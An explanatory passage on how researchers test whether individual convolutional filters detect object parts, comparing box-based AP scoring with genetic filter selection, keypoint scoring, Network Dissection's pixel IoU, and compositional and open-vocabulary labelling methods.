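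An AP of 30 per cent still allows many errors. A detector reaches it, for example, if half of its boxes are correct until it has found 60 per cent of the instances.

### Why a part may need several filters

A wheel looks like a circle from the side and a narrow ellipse from an oblique angle, and a single filter may respond to one view but miss the other. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they scored single filters of VGG-16 on car keypoints. Over all the images, the best filter for each keypoint had a mean AP of 0.38. When they divided the images into five viewpoints, such as front and side, and used each keypoint's score from its best viewpoint, the mean rose to 0.58. Single filters clearly had trouble with changes of view, although part of the increase comes from taking the best of five results. Some views are also easier, since a classifier trained on keypoint labels improved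 too, from 0.58 to 0.78.

Combining filters helps if they find different instances. Suppose the images contain four wheels, and one filter ranks the two side-on wheels first and second but misses the two oblique ones. Its AP is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. If a second filter does the same for the two oblique wheels, the pooled list can begin with four correct boxes, which raises AP to 1.00. If the second filter finds the same side-on wheels instead, pooling adds no recall, and AP is at most 0.50.

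Pooling filters can also make detection worse. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a set's output as the union of its filters' boxes, with each box still scored by the height of its peak. False boxes from a filter with large responses can therefore rank above correct boxes from a filter with smaller ones.

### A genetic search for the best set

The researchers describe a set of filters by a binary vector $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \ldots, z_N)$ with one entry for each of the $N$ filters in the layer. The entry $z_i$ is 1 if the set includes filter $i$ and 0 if it does not. For each part, they look for the vector whose pooled boxes have the highest AP:

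$$\mathbf{z}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{z}}\; \mathrm{AP}\Big(\bigcup_{i\,:\,z_i = 1} \mathrm{det}_i\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{det}_i$ stands for the boxes of filter $i$. The 256 filters of layer 5 form $2^{256}$ possible sets, about $10^{77}$, so nobody can try them all. The researchers use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. Create 200 random vectors. Each entry is 1 with a probability of 0.02, so in layer 5 a vector starts with about five filters on average.
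2. Pool the boxes of each vector's filters and calculate the AP, which serves as the vector's fitness.
3. Draw the parents of the next generation at random, with better chances for vectors of higher fitness.
4. With a probability of 0.7, let two parents exchange sections of their vectors (crossover). The offspring then has some filters from each.
5. With a probability of 0.3, change entries at random (mutation), which adds or removes filters.
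6. Repeat from step 2 for 100 generations.

The search therefore scores up to 20,000 vectors for each part. Starting with only five filters makes sense because most filters are unrelated to a given part, and the search can add others where they raise AP. A vector with half its entries set to 1 would start with 128 filters and produce many false boxes.

The method can only pool boxes, so it cannot require two filters to respond together or treat one filter's response as evidence against a part.

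### What the search adds in layer 5

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compare the selected sets with three simpler choices. The scores are means over the 105 parts for the AlexNet tuned for object detection.

| Filters used for each part | mAP, layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Best single filter | 19.0 |
| Set selected by the genetic algorithm (about 19 filters on average) | 24.2 |
| The same number of filters, taken in order of their individual AP | 18.8 |
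| All 256 filters | 9.2 |

Combining the individually best filters works no better than using just one. The researchers explain that these filters often respond to the same aspect of the part, so adding more contributes mainly false boxes. Of the filters the genetic algorithm selects, 57 per cent are not among the individually best. In one photograph of a blue car, the top-ranked filters locate two wheels but don't fit a third, much smaller one, and in another photograph they misplace a large wheel. The genetic algorithm's set boxes every wheel in both photographs.

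The set of all 256 filters contains every box that any smaller set has, so it has at least as many correct boxes. Its mAP is still less than half that of the best single filter because false boxes lower the score so much.

To find out whether the result depends on the random start, the researchers ran the search ten times for car wheels. The sets had 16 filters on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and their mean AP was 39.42, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The search thus finds almost equally good sets each time, at least for this part. But the sets differed in size, so some of their filters must be interchangeable or contribute almost nothing. A filter's presence in the set for car wheels is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that it detects wheels.

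The gain from combining filters varies widely from part to part. For car wheels, the best single filter has an AP of 35.4, and about fifteen more filters add only 4 points. For people's heads, the search selected only one filter, with an AP of 58.2. For cow heads, it selected 34 filters and raised AP from 24.6 to 41.7. The search should never do worse than the best single filter, since a set of one filter is among the candidates, so the size of the gain is what matters.

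Some of the selected filters appear in the sets for several object classes. The researchers checked these filters individually and found that they did well on equivalent parts of different objects, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. PASCAL-Part lists the wheels of each vehicle class separately, so one good wheel filter can add several parts to the count of those that emerge. Responding to the wheels of other classes also doesn't lower the filter's score, because the researchers score car wheels only on images of cars, where no bicycle wheel can count as a false positive.

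### The main count: 34 parts or 71

In layer 5, the best layer, the selected sets of filters detect 34 of the 105 annotated parts with an AP above 30 per cent and 71 with a recall above 50 per cent. So about a third of the parts have a detector by the AP criterion, and about two thirds by the recall criterion.

Gonzalez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (2017), lists the scores for 46 of the parts. The scores range from below 1 to above 80.

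| Part | Best single filter (AP) | Selected set (AP) | Filters in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Aeroplane body | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Cow head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Car wheel | 35.4 | 39.4 | 17 |
| Horse leg | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Car door | 16.5 | 24.0 | 23 |
| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
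| Person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Car mirror | 0.4 | 0.7 | 12 |

Of the 46 listed parts, 12 exceed 30 per cent with their best single filter and 17 with the selected set of filters. The five that need several filters to exceed 30 per cent are aeroplane bodies, horse legs and the heads of birds, cows and sheep.

The car door shows how much recall and AP can differ. Its set of filters finds about 80 per cent of the annotated doors, one of the highest recalls that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report. But its AP is only 24, so precision averages about 30 per cent on the way to that recall (24 / 80), which means most of the set's detections are not doors. For horse ears and cat eyes, even recall is low, and the researchers conclude that no filters respond systematically to these parts.

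Coverage is a weak test when it sets no limit on false boxes. Every peak yields a part-shaped box, so a set of 19 filters can produce hundreds of them inside one cow, and some will land on the right spot whatever the filters respond to. Adding filters also never lowers coverage, so all 256 together would cover at least as many parts as the selected sets, even though the full set has an mAP of only 9.2. Of the two counts, 34 is much closer to what most people mean by a detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues similarly conclude that some sets cover their parts well but are weak detectors because they also respond to other things.

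### Large parts score higher

Larger parts tend to have a higher AP. Horse torsos, for example, reach 72.3 and horse ears 6.6. Across the 105 parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues find a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its average size relative to the object. In a linear fit, size therefore accounts for about half of the variation in AP (0.7² = 0.49).

The wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people are clear exceptions. They take up only about 20 per cent of the object's area, yet have an AP of around 60. The researchers suggest that such parts emerge because they are especially useful for recognising the object.

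At least some of the correlation comes from the measuring procedure, which favours torsos over ears because a position error reduces a torso's overlap less and a torso's place in the crop is easier to predict. Even if the network had equally reliable filters for both parts, the torso filters would score higher. The correlation shows that the procedure finds few detectors for small parts, but it is harder to say how many the network has.

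### How much the count depends on the 30 per cent line

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call their cut-off "rather generous" and describe it as the level above which a part can be detected somewhat reliably. They don't derive it from anything. The 46 parts in the thesis give an idea of what other cut-offs would do. (These parts do slightly better than average, since 37 per cent of them pass at 30, compared with 32 per cent of all 105.)

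| Minimum AP | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that pass, of 46 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

The scores fall steadily, with no gap around 30 to separate detectors from the rest. Bird heads (30.3) and people's hair (30.6) only just pass, and horse heads (27.7) only just fail. If the full list follows the same pattern, moving the cut-off by five points either way would change the count of 34 by about six. It is therefore safe to say that about a third of the parts emerge at cut-offs near 30, but the exact count has little meaning.

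Six of the 46 parts exceed the 30 per cent cut-off with a single edge or colour filter from layer 1: bottle bodies and the torsos of horses, sheep, cows, cats and birds. By the researchers' criterion, these parts would already have emerged in the first layer, which can't be right. The likely explanation is their position in the crop. Raising the cut-off to 50 per cent wouldn't remove these doubtful cases. Nine parts would remain: these six, bicycle wheels, cat heads and people's heads.

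The position-only baseline described earlier would be a more informative standard than any fixed AP threshold. If layer 5 had to beat that baseline by a certain margin, bottle bodies would probably fail despite an AP of 87.3, and people's hair might pass comfortably with an AP of 30.6.

### The overlap required for a match

The count also depends on the minimum IoU of 0.4. To see how much error this allows, take a predicted box with exactly the right size and shift it sideways by a fraction $d$ of its width. The shared area is then $1 - d$ of the box, and the combined area is $1 + d$, so

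$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

The IoU is at least 0.4 when $d$ is at most 3/7, or 43 per cent of the width. At the threshold of 0.5 usual for whole objects, the limit is 33 per cent. For a wheel 40 pixels wide, these limits are 17 and 13 pixels. Neighbouring responses in layer 5 are 16 pixels apart, so the difference between the two thresholds matters for small parts.

Results from trained detectors suggest how much the IoU threshold affects AP. In their later work on detectors that learn from part labels, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored one detector on people's heads, torsos and legs. The same boxes had an AP of 44.7 when a match required an IoU of 0.5 and 65.5 when it required 0.3. No published figure shows what the filters of the 2016 study would score at 0.5, but the count would surely be lower than 34.

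### Object crops and training images

Each test uses only crops of the object that the part belongs to, so the filters can produce few false boxes. A filter that responds to car wheels may also respond to dinner plates and clocks, but the test would not show this. The scores therefore measure how well a filter locates a wheel in an image already cropped to a car.

The researchers also score the filters on images they had already used several times. The AlexNet had learned to recognise these objects, without part labels. The researchers then fitted the regressors to the part boxes in the same images, and the genetic algorithm chose the sets of filters that gave the highest AP on those images.

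Overfitting is most likely for the rarest parts. A part needs only eleven instances to be in the list of 105, and each of the regressor's four formulas has eleven weights. If every instance had just one peak, the regressor could place all eleven boxes exactly, even if the filter's responses had no real connection with the part. Peaks elsewhere in the crop would still produce false boxes. With so few instances, part of the score of the best of 20,000 candidate sets will also be due to chance. Neither effect should matter much for a person's head, which has far more instances.

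A simple remedy would be to fit the regressors and select the filters on half of the images, then calculate AP on the other half. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues publish no such score for the filters, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The stability test on car wheels doesn't measure it, because all ten runs used the same images.

They reply that they chose these conditions on purpose. They describe the settings as "designed to be favorable to the emergence of parts", and add that regression and the search for the best set help the filters further. If only 34 parts emerge with this help, fewer would emerge in a stricter test. So they call 34 a modest number and present it as a correction to the impression left by pictures of a few strong responses.

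The lenient test supports the claim that most annotated parts lack a detector, because the filters still failed it for 71 of the 105 parts by the AP criterion. The same leniency weakens the claim that the remaining 34 parts have detectors. A part can pass because a filter responds to it, because it sits in a predictable place, or because one of the many sets of filters happened to fit the images.

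The favourable conditions also don't make 34 an upper limit on what the layer represents, because the search considers only pooled boxes from separate filters. A part that appears as a pattern of responses across many filters, none specific to it, would score badly even if the layer represents it reliably.

### A more lenient rule for a match

In Wang and colleagues' test, the best single filter detects car wheels with an AP of 0.86, compared with 0.354 for the best single filter in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' test.

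The most obvious difference is the rule for a match. The keypoint rule of Wang and colleagues ignores the size of the box and allows 56 pixels, a quarter of the crop's 224-pixel shorter side.

Suppose a wheel takes up two fifths of a car's height, or about 90 pixels in such a crop. A detection centred 56 pixels to one side of the wheel's centre counts as correct. A box of exactly the right size there has an IoU of (90 − 56) / (90 + 56) = 0.23, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues would count it as false. A circle with a radius of 56 pixels also covers about a tenth of a crop that is twice as wide as it is high. With two wheels in view, a random point would be close enough to one of them up to a fifth of the time.

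A filter that peaks on or near a wheel can thus get full credit without a regressor and without indicating the wheel's size. Wheels also look similar from car to car, which suits a filter with a fixed pattern.

Other differences could also contribute to the 50-point gap. Wang and colleagues chose from the 512 filters at the end of VGG-16's fourth block, whereas the 35.4 comes from the 256 filters of AlexNet's fifth layer. Most of their images came from ImageNet, though they report similar results on the smaller number from PASCAL. Their test was stricter in one respect, because they scored the filters on validation images and fitted no boxes to part annotations, although they did pick the best filter for each keypoint by its score. Nobody has published results for the same filters under both rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rule.

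The wheel is also an exception within their results. The best single filters reach 0.44 for the windscreen, 0.38 for the headlight, 0.33 for the car's front, 0.30 for the rear window, 0.19 for the rear light and 0.13 for the side. So even with this much error allowed, single filters do poorly on most of a car's keypoints. Both studies find good filters for wheels and weak ones for much of the rest of the car, although their wheel scores differ widely.

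### Trained part detectors as a yardstick

Whether an AP of 24 or 30 is low depends on how hard the task is. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues later trained detectors on labels for the same 105 parts, and their results give a rough standard. Their basic AlexNet detector with box regression has an mAP of 24.5, which rises to 29.5 with added information about the whole object. The corresponding VGG-16 detectors reach 35.8 and 40.1. Without box regression, the basic AlexNet detector scores 22.1 on parts, while the same kind of model scores 48.5 on whole objects from the same 20 classes. Parts are evidently hard to detect even for a network trained on part labels.

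The selected filter sets have an mAP of 24.2, almost the same as the basic trained detector, but the conditions are too different to conclude that the filters are equally good.

| | Filter sets, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | Single filters, Wang and colleagues | Trained detectors, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | crops of the right object | crops of the right object | whole images |
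| Images scored | training images | validation images | validation images |
| Rule for a match | IoU of at least 0.4 | centre within, for example, 56 pixels | IoU above 0.5 |
| Use of part labels | fitting the regressors, choosing the set | choosing the filter | training the network |
| Mean AP | 24.2 | 38 (cars only) | 24.5 with AlexNet, 35.8 with VGG-16 |

Every difference between the filter sets and the trained detectors favours the filters, except that the detectors were trained on part labels. A trained detector would presumably score far above 24.5 if it processed only crops of the right object, from images it had already learned from. Still, the basic AlexNet detector falls short of the 30 per cent line on average in its own harder test, so an AP of 30 isn't a trivial achievement for a network of that generation.

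A fair comparison would score filters and a trained detector under the same protocol, as Wang and colleagues did for keypoints. They trained a linear classifier on keypoint labels, using the responses of all the filters in the layer that contained their single filters. For car wheels, the classifier reached an AP of 0.97 and the best single filter reached 0.86, so one filter did nearly as well as the whole layer. Averaged over the seven car keypoints, the classifier scored 0.58 and the best single filters scored 0.38. The layer therefore holds considerably more information about most of these keypoints than its best single filter does.

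## Scoring filters by pixel overlap with part masks

Box scoring starts from an annotated part and searches for filters that locate it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead started from a filter and searched for the label that best matches its strong responses. Only 234 of the 1,197 labels in their Broden dataset are parts, so a filter that doesn't detect a part can still get a label, such as "dog", "chequered" or "green".

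### How the method labels a filter

Network Dissection treats each filter $k$ as if it were a program for outlining some concept in an image, and measures how well it does the job:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the filter's feature map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that 0.5 per cent of the filter's responses exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the resolution of the annotation masks by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest responses. Each response sits at the centre of its receptive field.
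4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the filter's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare this mask with the annotated mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, and calculate one IoU for the whole dataset.
6. Give the filter the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The IoU in step 5 is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

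The sums cover every image that has at least one label of the same category as $c$. For "wheel", these are all images with any part label, even if they show no wheel. A wheel filter's responses to plates in those images can therefore lower its score, whereas box scoring uses only crops of vehicles.

Adding up the pixels before dividing gives large instances more weight. Suppose a filter's mask covers half of a 10,000-pixel wheel in one photograph and misses a 400-pixel wheel in another. The IoU over both images is 5,000 / 10,400 = 0.48, even though the filter found only one of the two wheels.

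The threshold in step 2 passes only 0.5 per cent of positions. A feature map in AlexNet's layer 5 has 169 positions, so an average of 0.85 positions pass per image. A selective filter has an empty mask in most images and several marked positions in a few.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different labels its filters receive. If 12 filters get the label "head" and four get "wheel", the layer has 16 part filters but only two unique part detectors.

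### Differences from box scoring

This procedure fits only the choice of label to the part annotations. It uses no regressor to improve the match between the filter's mask and the part.

A filter's mask has some chance of overlapping well with a part mask because its size doesn't depend on the receptive field. An uncorrected layer 5 box is 163 pixels wide, but a single strong response marks only a small patch around its centre. If the neighbouring responses are zero, a response at twice the threshold marks an area of about 160 pixels, and one at ten times the threshold marks about 690. For a wheel of 40 by 40 pixels, the smaller patch has an IoU of at most 0.10 and the larger at most 0.43. A filter's mask is therefore more likely to be too small for a part than too large, the reverse of the problem with uncorrected layer 5 boxes.

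| | Box scoring | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | a part | a filter |
| Images | crops of the right object | images from several datasets |
| Responses used | all peaks, ranked by height | the highest 0.5 per cent |
| Use of part labels | fitting regressors, choosing filters | choosing the label |
| Part labels | 105, specific to an object class | 234, shared by all objects |
| Minimum IoU | 0.4 for each box | 0.04 over the whole dataset |
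| Result | parts with a detector | one label per filter |

The IoU thresholds of 0.4 and 0.04 aren't directly comparable, because the first is used to match a single box to a single part. The 0.04 threshold applies to IoU computed over all instances together, so every missed wheel and every stray response lowers the score.

### How coverage limits the score

As with boxes, the IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If the filter's mask covers a fraction $q$ of all pixels in the scored images and the part covers a fraction $p$, then

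$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \min\left(\frac{q}{p}, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

If the mask and the part were independent, they would share a fraction $pq$ of the pixels, giving a chance value of $pq / (p + q - pq)$.

If a filter's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a part covers 2 per cent, the highest possible score is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, reached when the entire mask lies on the part. The score expected by chance is 0.0001 / 0.0249, or about 0.004, so a score of 0.04 is about ten times chance.

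For a filter to reach 0.04, the shared area must be at least $0.04\,(p+q)/1.04$. The requirements when $q$ is 0.5 per cent are as follows.

| Part's share of all pixels | Ceiling | Chance value | Share of the filter's mask that must lie on the part | Share of the part that the mask must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 4% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% | 8% |
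| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4% |

A single threshold is therefore much harder to meet for some parts than for others. Four fifths of the filter's mask must lie on a part that covers 10 per cent of the pixels, but a twelfth is enough for a part that covers 0.5 per cent. No filter can pass for a part that covers more than 12.5 per cent or less than 0.02 per cent. Box scoring favours large parts such as torsos, whereas Network Dissection favours parts whose total area is close to that of the filter's mask.

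A part's total area depends on how common it is as well as on its size. If a part fills 4 per cent of each image it appears in, but appears in only one in 200 scored images, it covers 0.02 per cent of all pixels. Even a filter that responds more strongly to this part than to anything else can't score above 0.04, because step 2 gives every filter a mask of about the same total size. Once the mask has covered every instance of the part, the filter's weaker responses to other things fill the rest.

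These figures are only a guide, because the mask may not cover exactly 0.5 per cent of the scored pixels. The 0.5 per cent is a share of positions in the feature maps, and interpolation can enlarge or shrink the marked area. It is also a share of all of Broden, while the IoU for a part uses only the images with part labels. If those images made up a third of the dataset and contained all of a filter's strong responses, its mask would cover 1.5 per cent of their pixels, and the highest possible IoU for a part covering 2 per cent would rise from 0.25 to 0.75.

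### Competition between labels

Each filter gets only the label with the highest IoU, so it can be labelled with an object even if its IoU with a part is also above 0.04. Suppose that, in the scored images, dogs cover 1 per cent of the pixels, dog heads 0.25 per cent, and the heads of all animals and people together 2 per cent. A filter's mask covers 0.5 per cent. Of this, 0.2 percentage points lie on dog heads, 0.05 on the rest of the dog, and the remaining 0.25 on things that are neither dogs nor heads.

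- For "dog", the IoU is 0.25 / (0.5 + 1 − 0.25) = 0.20.
- For "head", it is 0.2 / (0.5 + 2 − 0.2) = 0.09.
- For "dog head", it would be 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.25 − 0.2) = 0.36, but Broden has no such label.

Network Dissection labels the filter "dog" and counts it as an object detector, although four fifths of its overlap with dogs is on the head. With the object-specific part labels of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, it might well have counted as a dog-head detector. Some of the object detectors that Network Dissection reports could therefore be detectors for a part of one kind of object.

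Coverage has the opposite effect on colours, putting them at a disadvantage. Broden's eleven colour names divide up all the annotated pixels, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent of them. A filter mask covering 0.5 per cent of the pixels can reach an intersection over union of at most 0.055 with such a colour, so even a filter that responds only to one colour could easily get a different label.

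A filter that seems to detect a part can also be labelled as a texture. People described one filter in layer 4 of an AlexNet trained on scenes as a window detector, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". Both descriptions fit a grid of window panes, but only "window" names something that could be part of a building.

### How often people accept the part labels

Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels for this scene-trained AlexNet, and the journal version by Zhou and colleagues breaks the results down by type of concept. For comparison, the researchers used short phrases that people had written for the filters in the 2014 study of scene networks. Where three writers disagreed, they kept the most confident writer's phrase. New raters then judged whether each phrase was valid. A filter with a valid phrase counted as interpretable, whether or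 not its IoU exceeded 0.04.

For each interpretable filter, raters saw a word or phrase and 15 images that highlighted the patches where the filter responded most strongly. They voted on whether the word or phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether it came from a person or Network Dissection.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filters | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
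| Interpretable filters | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| of these, object filters | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| of these, part filters | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Raters accept the method's part labels | – | – | 85% | 71% | 75% |
| Raters accept human phrases for part filters | – | – | 92% | 94% | 88% |
| Raters accept the method's labels of all types | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Part filters are rare at every depth. Layers 1 and 2 have none. In layer 5, 16 of the 194 interpretable filters (8 per cent) are part filters, and there are seven times as many object filters.

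Raters accepted the part labels more often than the method's labels as a whole, most clearly in layer 3. They also accepted the human phrases more often than the automatic labels, but the gap is uncertain because there were so few filters. The percentages for layer 5 correspond to 12 and 14 filters out of 16.

All 15 images came from the filter's strongest responses, so the votes don't show how many instances of the part the filter misses, or whether 0.04 is a sensible threshold. Training the network on scenes may also have kept the number of part filters low.

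### Is an IoU of 0.04 a match?

A filter can pass the test for a part that covers 2 per cent of the pixels even when four fifths of the filter's mask lies outside the part and the mask misses 95 per cent of the part's area. Few people would call such a filter a detector. The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben raises a general objection of this kind in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He proposes that a piece of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He considers the evidence for concepts in single filters very weak, partly because such filters "often only weakly coactivate" with the concepts they supposedly represent.

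Many filters score below even 0.04. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, report scores for descriptions that combine up to three labels. For 39 per cent of the filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained DenseNet-161, the descriptions found by the usual search method had a mean IoU of only 0.039. That search also considers single labels and returns the best description it finds, so the best single labels for these filters can't average more than 0.039 either.

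Bau and colleagues reply that their conclusions don't depend on the exact threshold. They say that a different threshold changes how many filters count as detectors in every network, but the ranking of the networks remains stable.

A ranking of networks that stays the same across thresholds doesn't show what share of filters detect parts. If one network has 60 detectors at a threshold of 0.04 and 30 at 0.08, and another has 40 and 20, the first has more at both thresholds. That is enough for comparing networks, which was the purpose of the study. But the share of filters that count as detectors halves in both networks, so a claim such as "8 per cent of the filters detect parts" needs a reason for the choice of threshold.

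At 2 per cent coverage, a perfect mask of the usual size has an IoU of 0.25, so 0.04 is about a sixth of the maximum. The objection therefore also goes too far if it treats 0.04 as 4 per cent of a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues single out filters for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25 as particularly good detectors. Dividing each IoU by its maximum would be fairer and would treat rare and common parts more equally, but a filter that only just passes would still be a weak detector.

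### Descriptions that combine several labels

A filter might have a low IoU because it responds to several things and Network Dissection gives it only one label. Mu and Andreas addressed this in 2020 with compositional explanations, which describe a filter by a logical formula such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". The formula produces a mask. AND keeps the pixels that carry both labels, OR keeps those that carry at least one, and AND NOT removes the pixels of the second label from those of the first. As in Network Dissection, the score is the IoU between this mask and the filter's.

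AND can restore the part distinctions that Broden's shared labels remove. Broden has no "dog head" label, but "head AND dog" selects the same pixels. In the example above, this formula would score 0.36, compared with 0.20 for "dog", so the filter's description would include the part. OR can reveal mixed responses. A filter labelled "wheel" might fit "wheel OR clock" better, which would suggest that it responds to round things with a rim.

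Longer formulas have an advantage in IoU that is unrelated to what the filter detects. The best formula of up to three labels scores at least as high as the best single label, because the candidates include every single label. With about 1,200 labels and three operators, there are roughly 15 billion candidates, and the best of so many will fit partly by chance. An IoU found by this search is therefore weaker evidence of what the filter detects than the same IoU for one label chosen in advance.

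Mu and Andreas used beam search to avoid calculating 15 billion IoU values for every filter. Beam search keeps the best few labels, combines each with every other label, keeps the best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. With the usual five candidates per round, this takes about 54,000 IoU calculations per filter on Broden. It can miss the best formula if the first step towards it has a low IoU.

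### Whether a better search raises the scores

La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU of any extension and a lower limit that at least one extension is certain to reach. It discards a partial formula, with all its extensions, once the upper limit falls below the highest lower limit found so far. The search ends when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

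The algorithm computes the limits by sorting pixels into those with exactly one label and those with several. For example, joining a second label with AND always removes the pixels that carry only one label, so their effect on the IoU is known without combining any masks. The remaining pixels leave some uncertainty, so the algorithm uses limits until it reaches a promising complete formula. On Broden it takes about 96 minutes per filter, slightly less than an unguided beam search.

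La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on the last convolutional layer of three networks trained on scenes, using the top 0.5 per cent of each filter's responses.

| Network | Filters for which beam search missed the best formula | Mean IoU for these filters, beam search | Mean IoU for these filters, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
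| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The better search changes many descriptions but hardly raises the scores, so a poor search is not the main reason for the low overlap. Even the best of 15 billion formulas gives a low overlap for these filters.

The changes matter more to someone who wants to know what a filter responds to. For one filter, beam search gave "(table OR sink) AND white" with an IoU of 0.036, and the guaranteed search gave "(white AND table) OR sink" with 0.040. The first formula means that the filter responds to sinks only when they are white, while the second includes sinks of any colour. The scores differ by 0.004, which suggests that neither reading deserves much confidence.

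### Weaker responses

The top 0.5 per cent excludes nearly all of a filter's responses, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco proposed in 2023 to describe the others as well. They used K-means clustering, which groups similar values, to divide each filter's responses into five ranges from lowest to highest. They then gave each range its own mask and formula.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used these ranges to describe 512 filters of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with formulas of up to three labels. They described the filters twice using the same photographs from ADE20K, one of the sources of Broden, once with masks drawn by people and once with masks from the segmentation model CAT-Seg.

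| Range of responses | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, machine masks | Share of active pixels that the formula covers, human masks | Labels shared by the two descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 35% | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 32% | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.105 | 28% | 82% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 23% | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 18% | 56% |

The weakest responses have the highest IoU with the labels, but this may partly reflect how much of the image they cover, because IoU rises with coverage. Two unrelated regions that each cover 36 per cent of the pixels have an IoU of 0.22 by chance, and low responses are common enough to cover large areas. La Rosa and Gilpin themselves consider the formulas for the lowest ranges often uninformative. The search tends to settle on a frequent label such as "building", whatever the filter responds to.

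The highest range is closest to Network Dissection's masks. In this range, the best formula that beam search finds covers only 18 per cent of the filter's active pixels on average. The mean IoU is 0.070 with a standard deviation of 0.044 between filters, and some filters match their formulas far better than average.

### Masks from a segmentation model

These methods can only find labels that someone has drawn masks for. Bau and colleagues point out that a filter that responds to a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however selective it is. This problem is worst for parts, because people can divide an object in many ways and drawing the pieces takes a lot of work.

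With an open-vocabulary segmentation model, nobody has to draw the part masks by hand. The user supplies a list of names, which can include names that were not in the model's training data, and the model assigns each pixel to the name that fits it best. To test whether a filter responds to door handles, a researcher can add "door handle" to the list and calculate the IoU between the resulting mask and the region where the filter is active.

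Overall, the machine masks gave about the same IoU as the human ones. In the highest activation range, however, the two descriptions of a filter shared only 56 per cent of their labels. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others are errors by the model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. The two kinds of mask can therefore give similar mean scores but different descriptions, especially for the strongest responses.

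The model also has to assign every pixel a name from the list, so if the right name is missing, it assigns a wrong one. If the list contains both "cat" and "animal", it has to assign one or the other. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend separate lists for separate levels of detail, which is essential for parts because every pixel of a bird's wing is also a pixel of the bird.

They tried this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. One of their lists named parts, such as "bird's wing", and others added colours, shapes and patterns, as in "curved bird's bill". Writing "bird's wing" instead of "wing" produced better masks. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.077, about the same as for the scene network.

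Given the same lists, four other segmentation models produced means between 0.042 and 0.068 for the same filters. La Rosa and Gilpin consider the models broadly comparable, and they had refined the lists for CAT-Seg, which may have helped it. Still, the highest mean is nearly double the lowest. Many filters would pass or fail a threshold such as 0.04 depending on who or what made the masks.

Scores depend just as much on the test images. When La Rosa and Gilpin described the bird network with human-drawn masks from ADE20K, which shows mostly rooms and streets, one formula involved "pool table" and had an IoU of 0.328. That is far above most scores in this area, yet no pool tables appear in the bird photographs. A high IoU shows that a filter's responses coincide with a label in the test images, but the filter may not detect the same thing in the images it learned from.

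The most telling result for part labels comes from one filter in the bird network. The method described it in terms of certain species and coloured birds when given a list of species, colours and body shapes, but in terms of specific parts of those birds when given a list of parts. A formula that could draw on all the lists scored highest. Whether such a filter counts as a part detector therefore depends on the list the researcher supplies. A formula can also hold only three labels, so it may leave out a part label that matches the filter less well than others.

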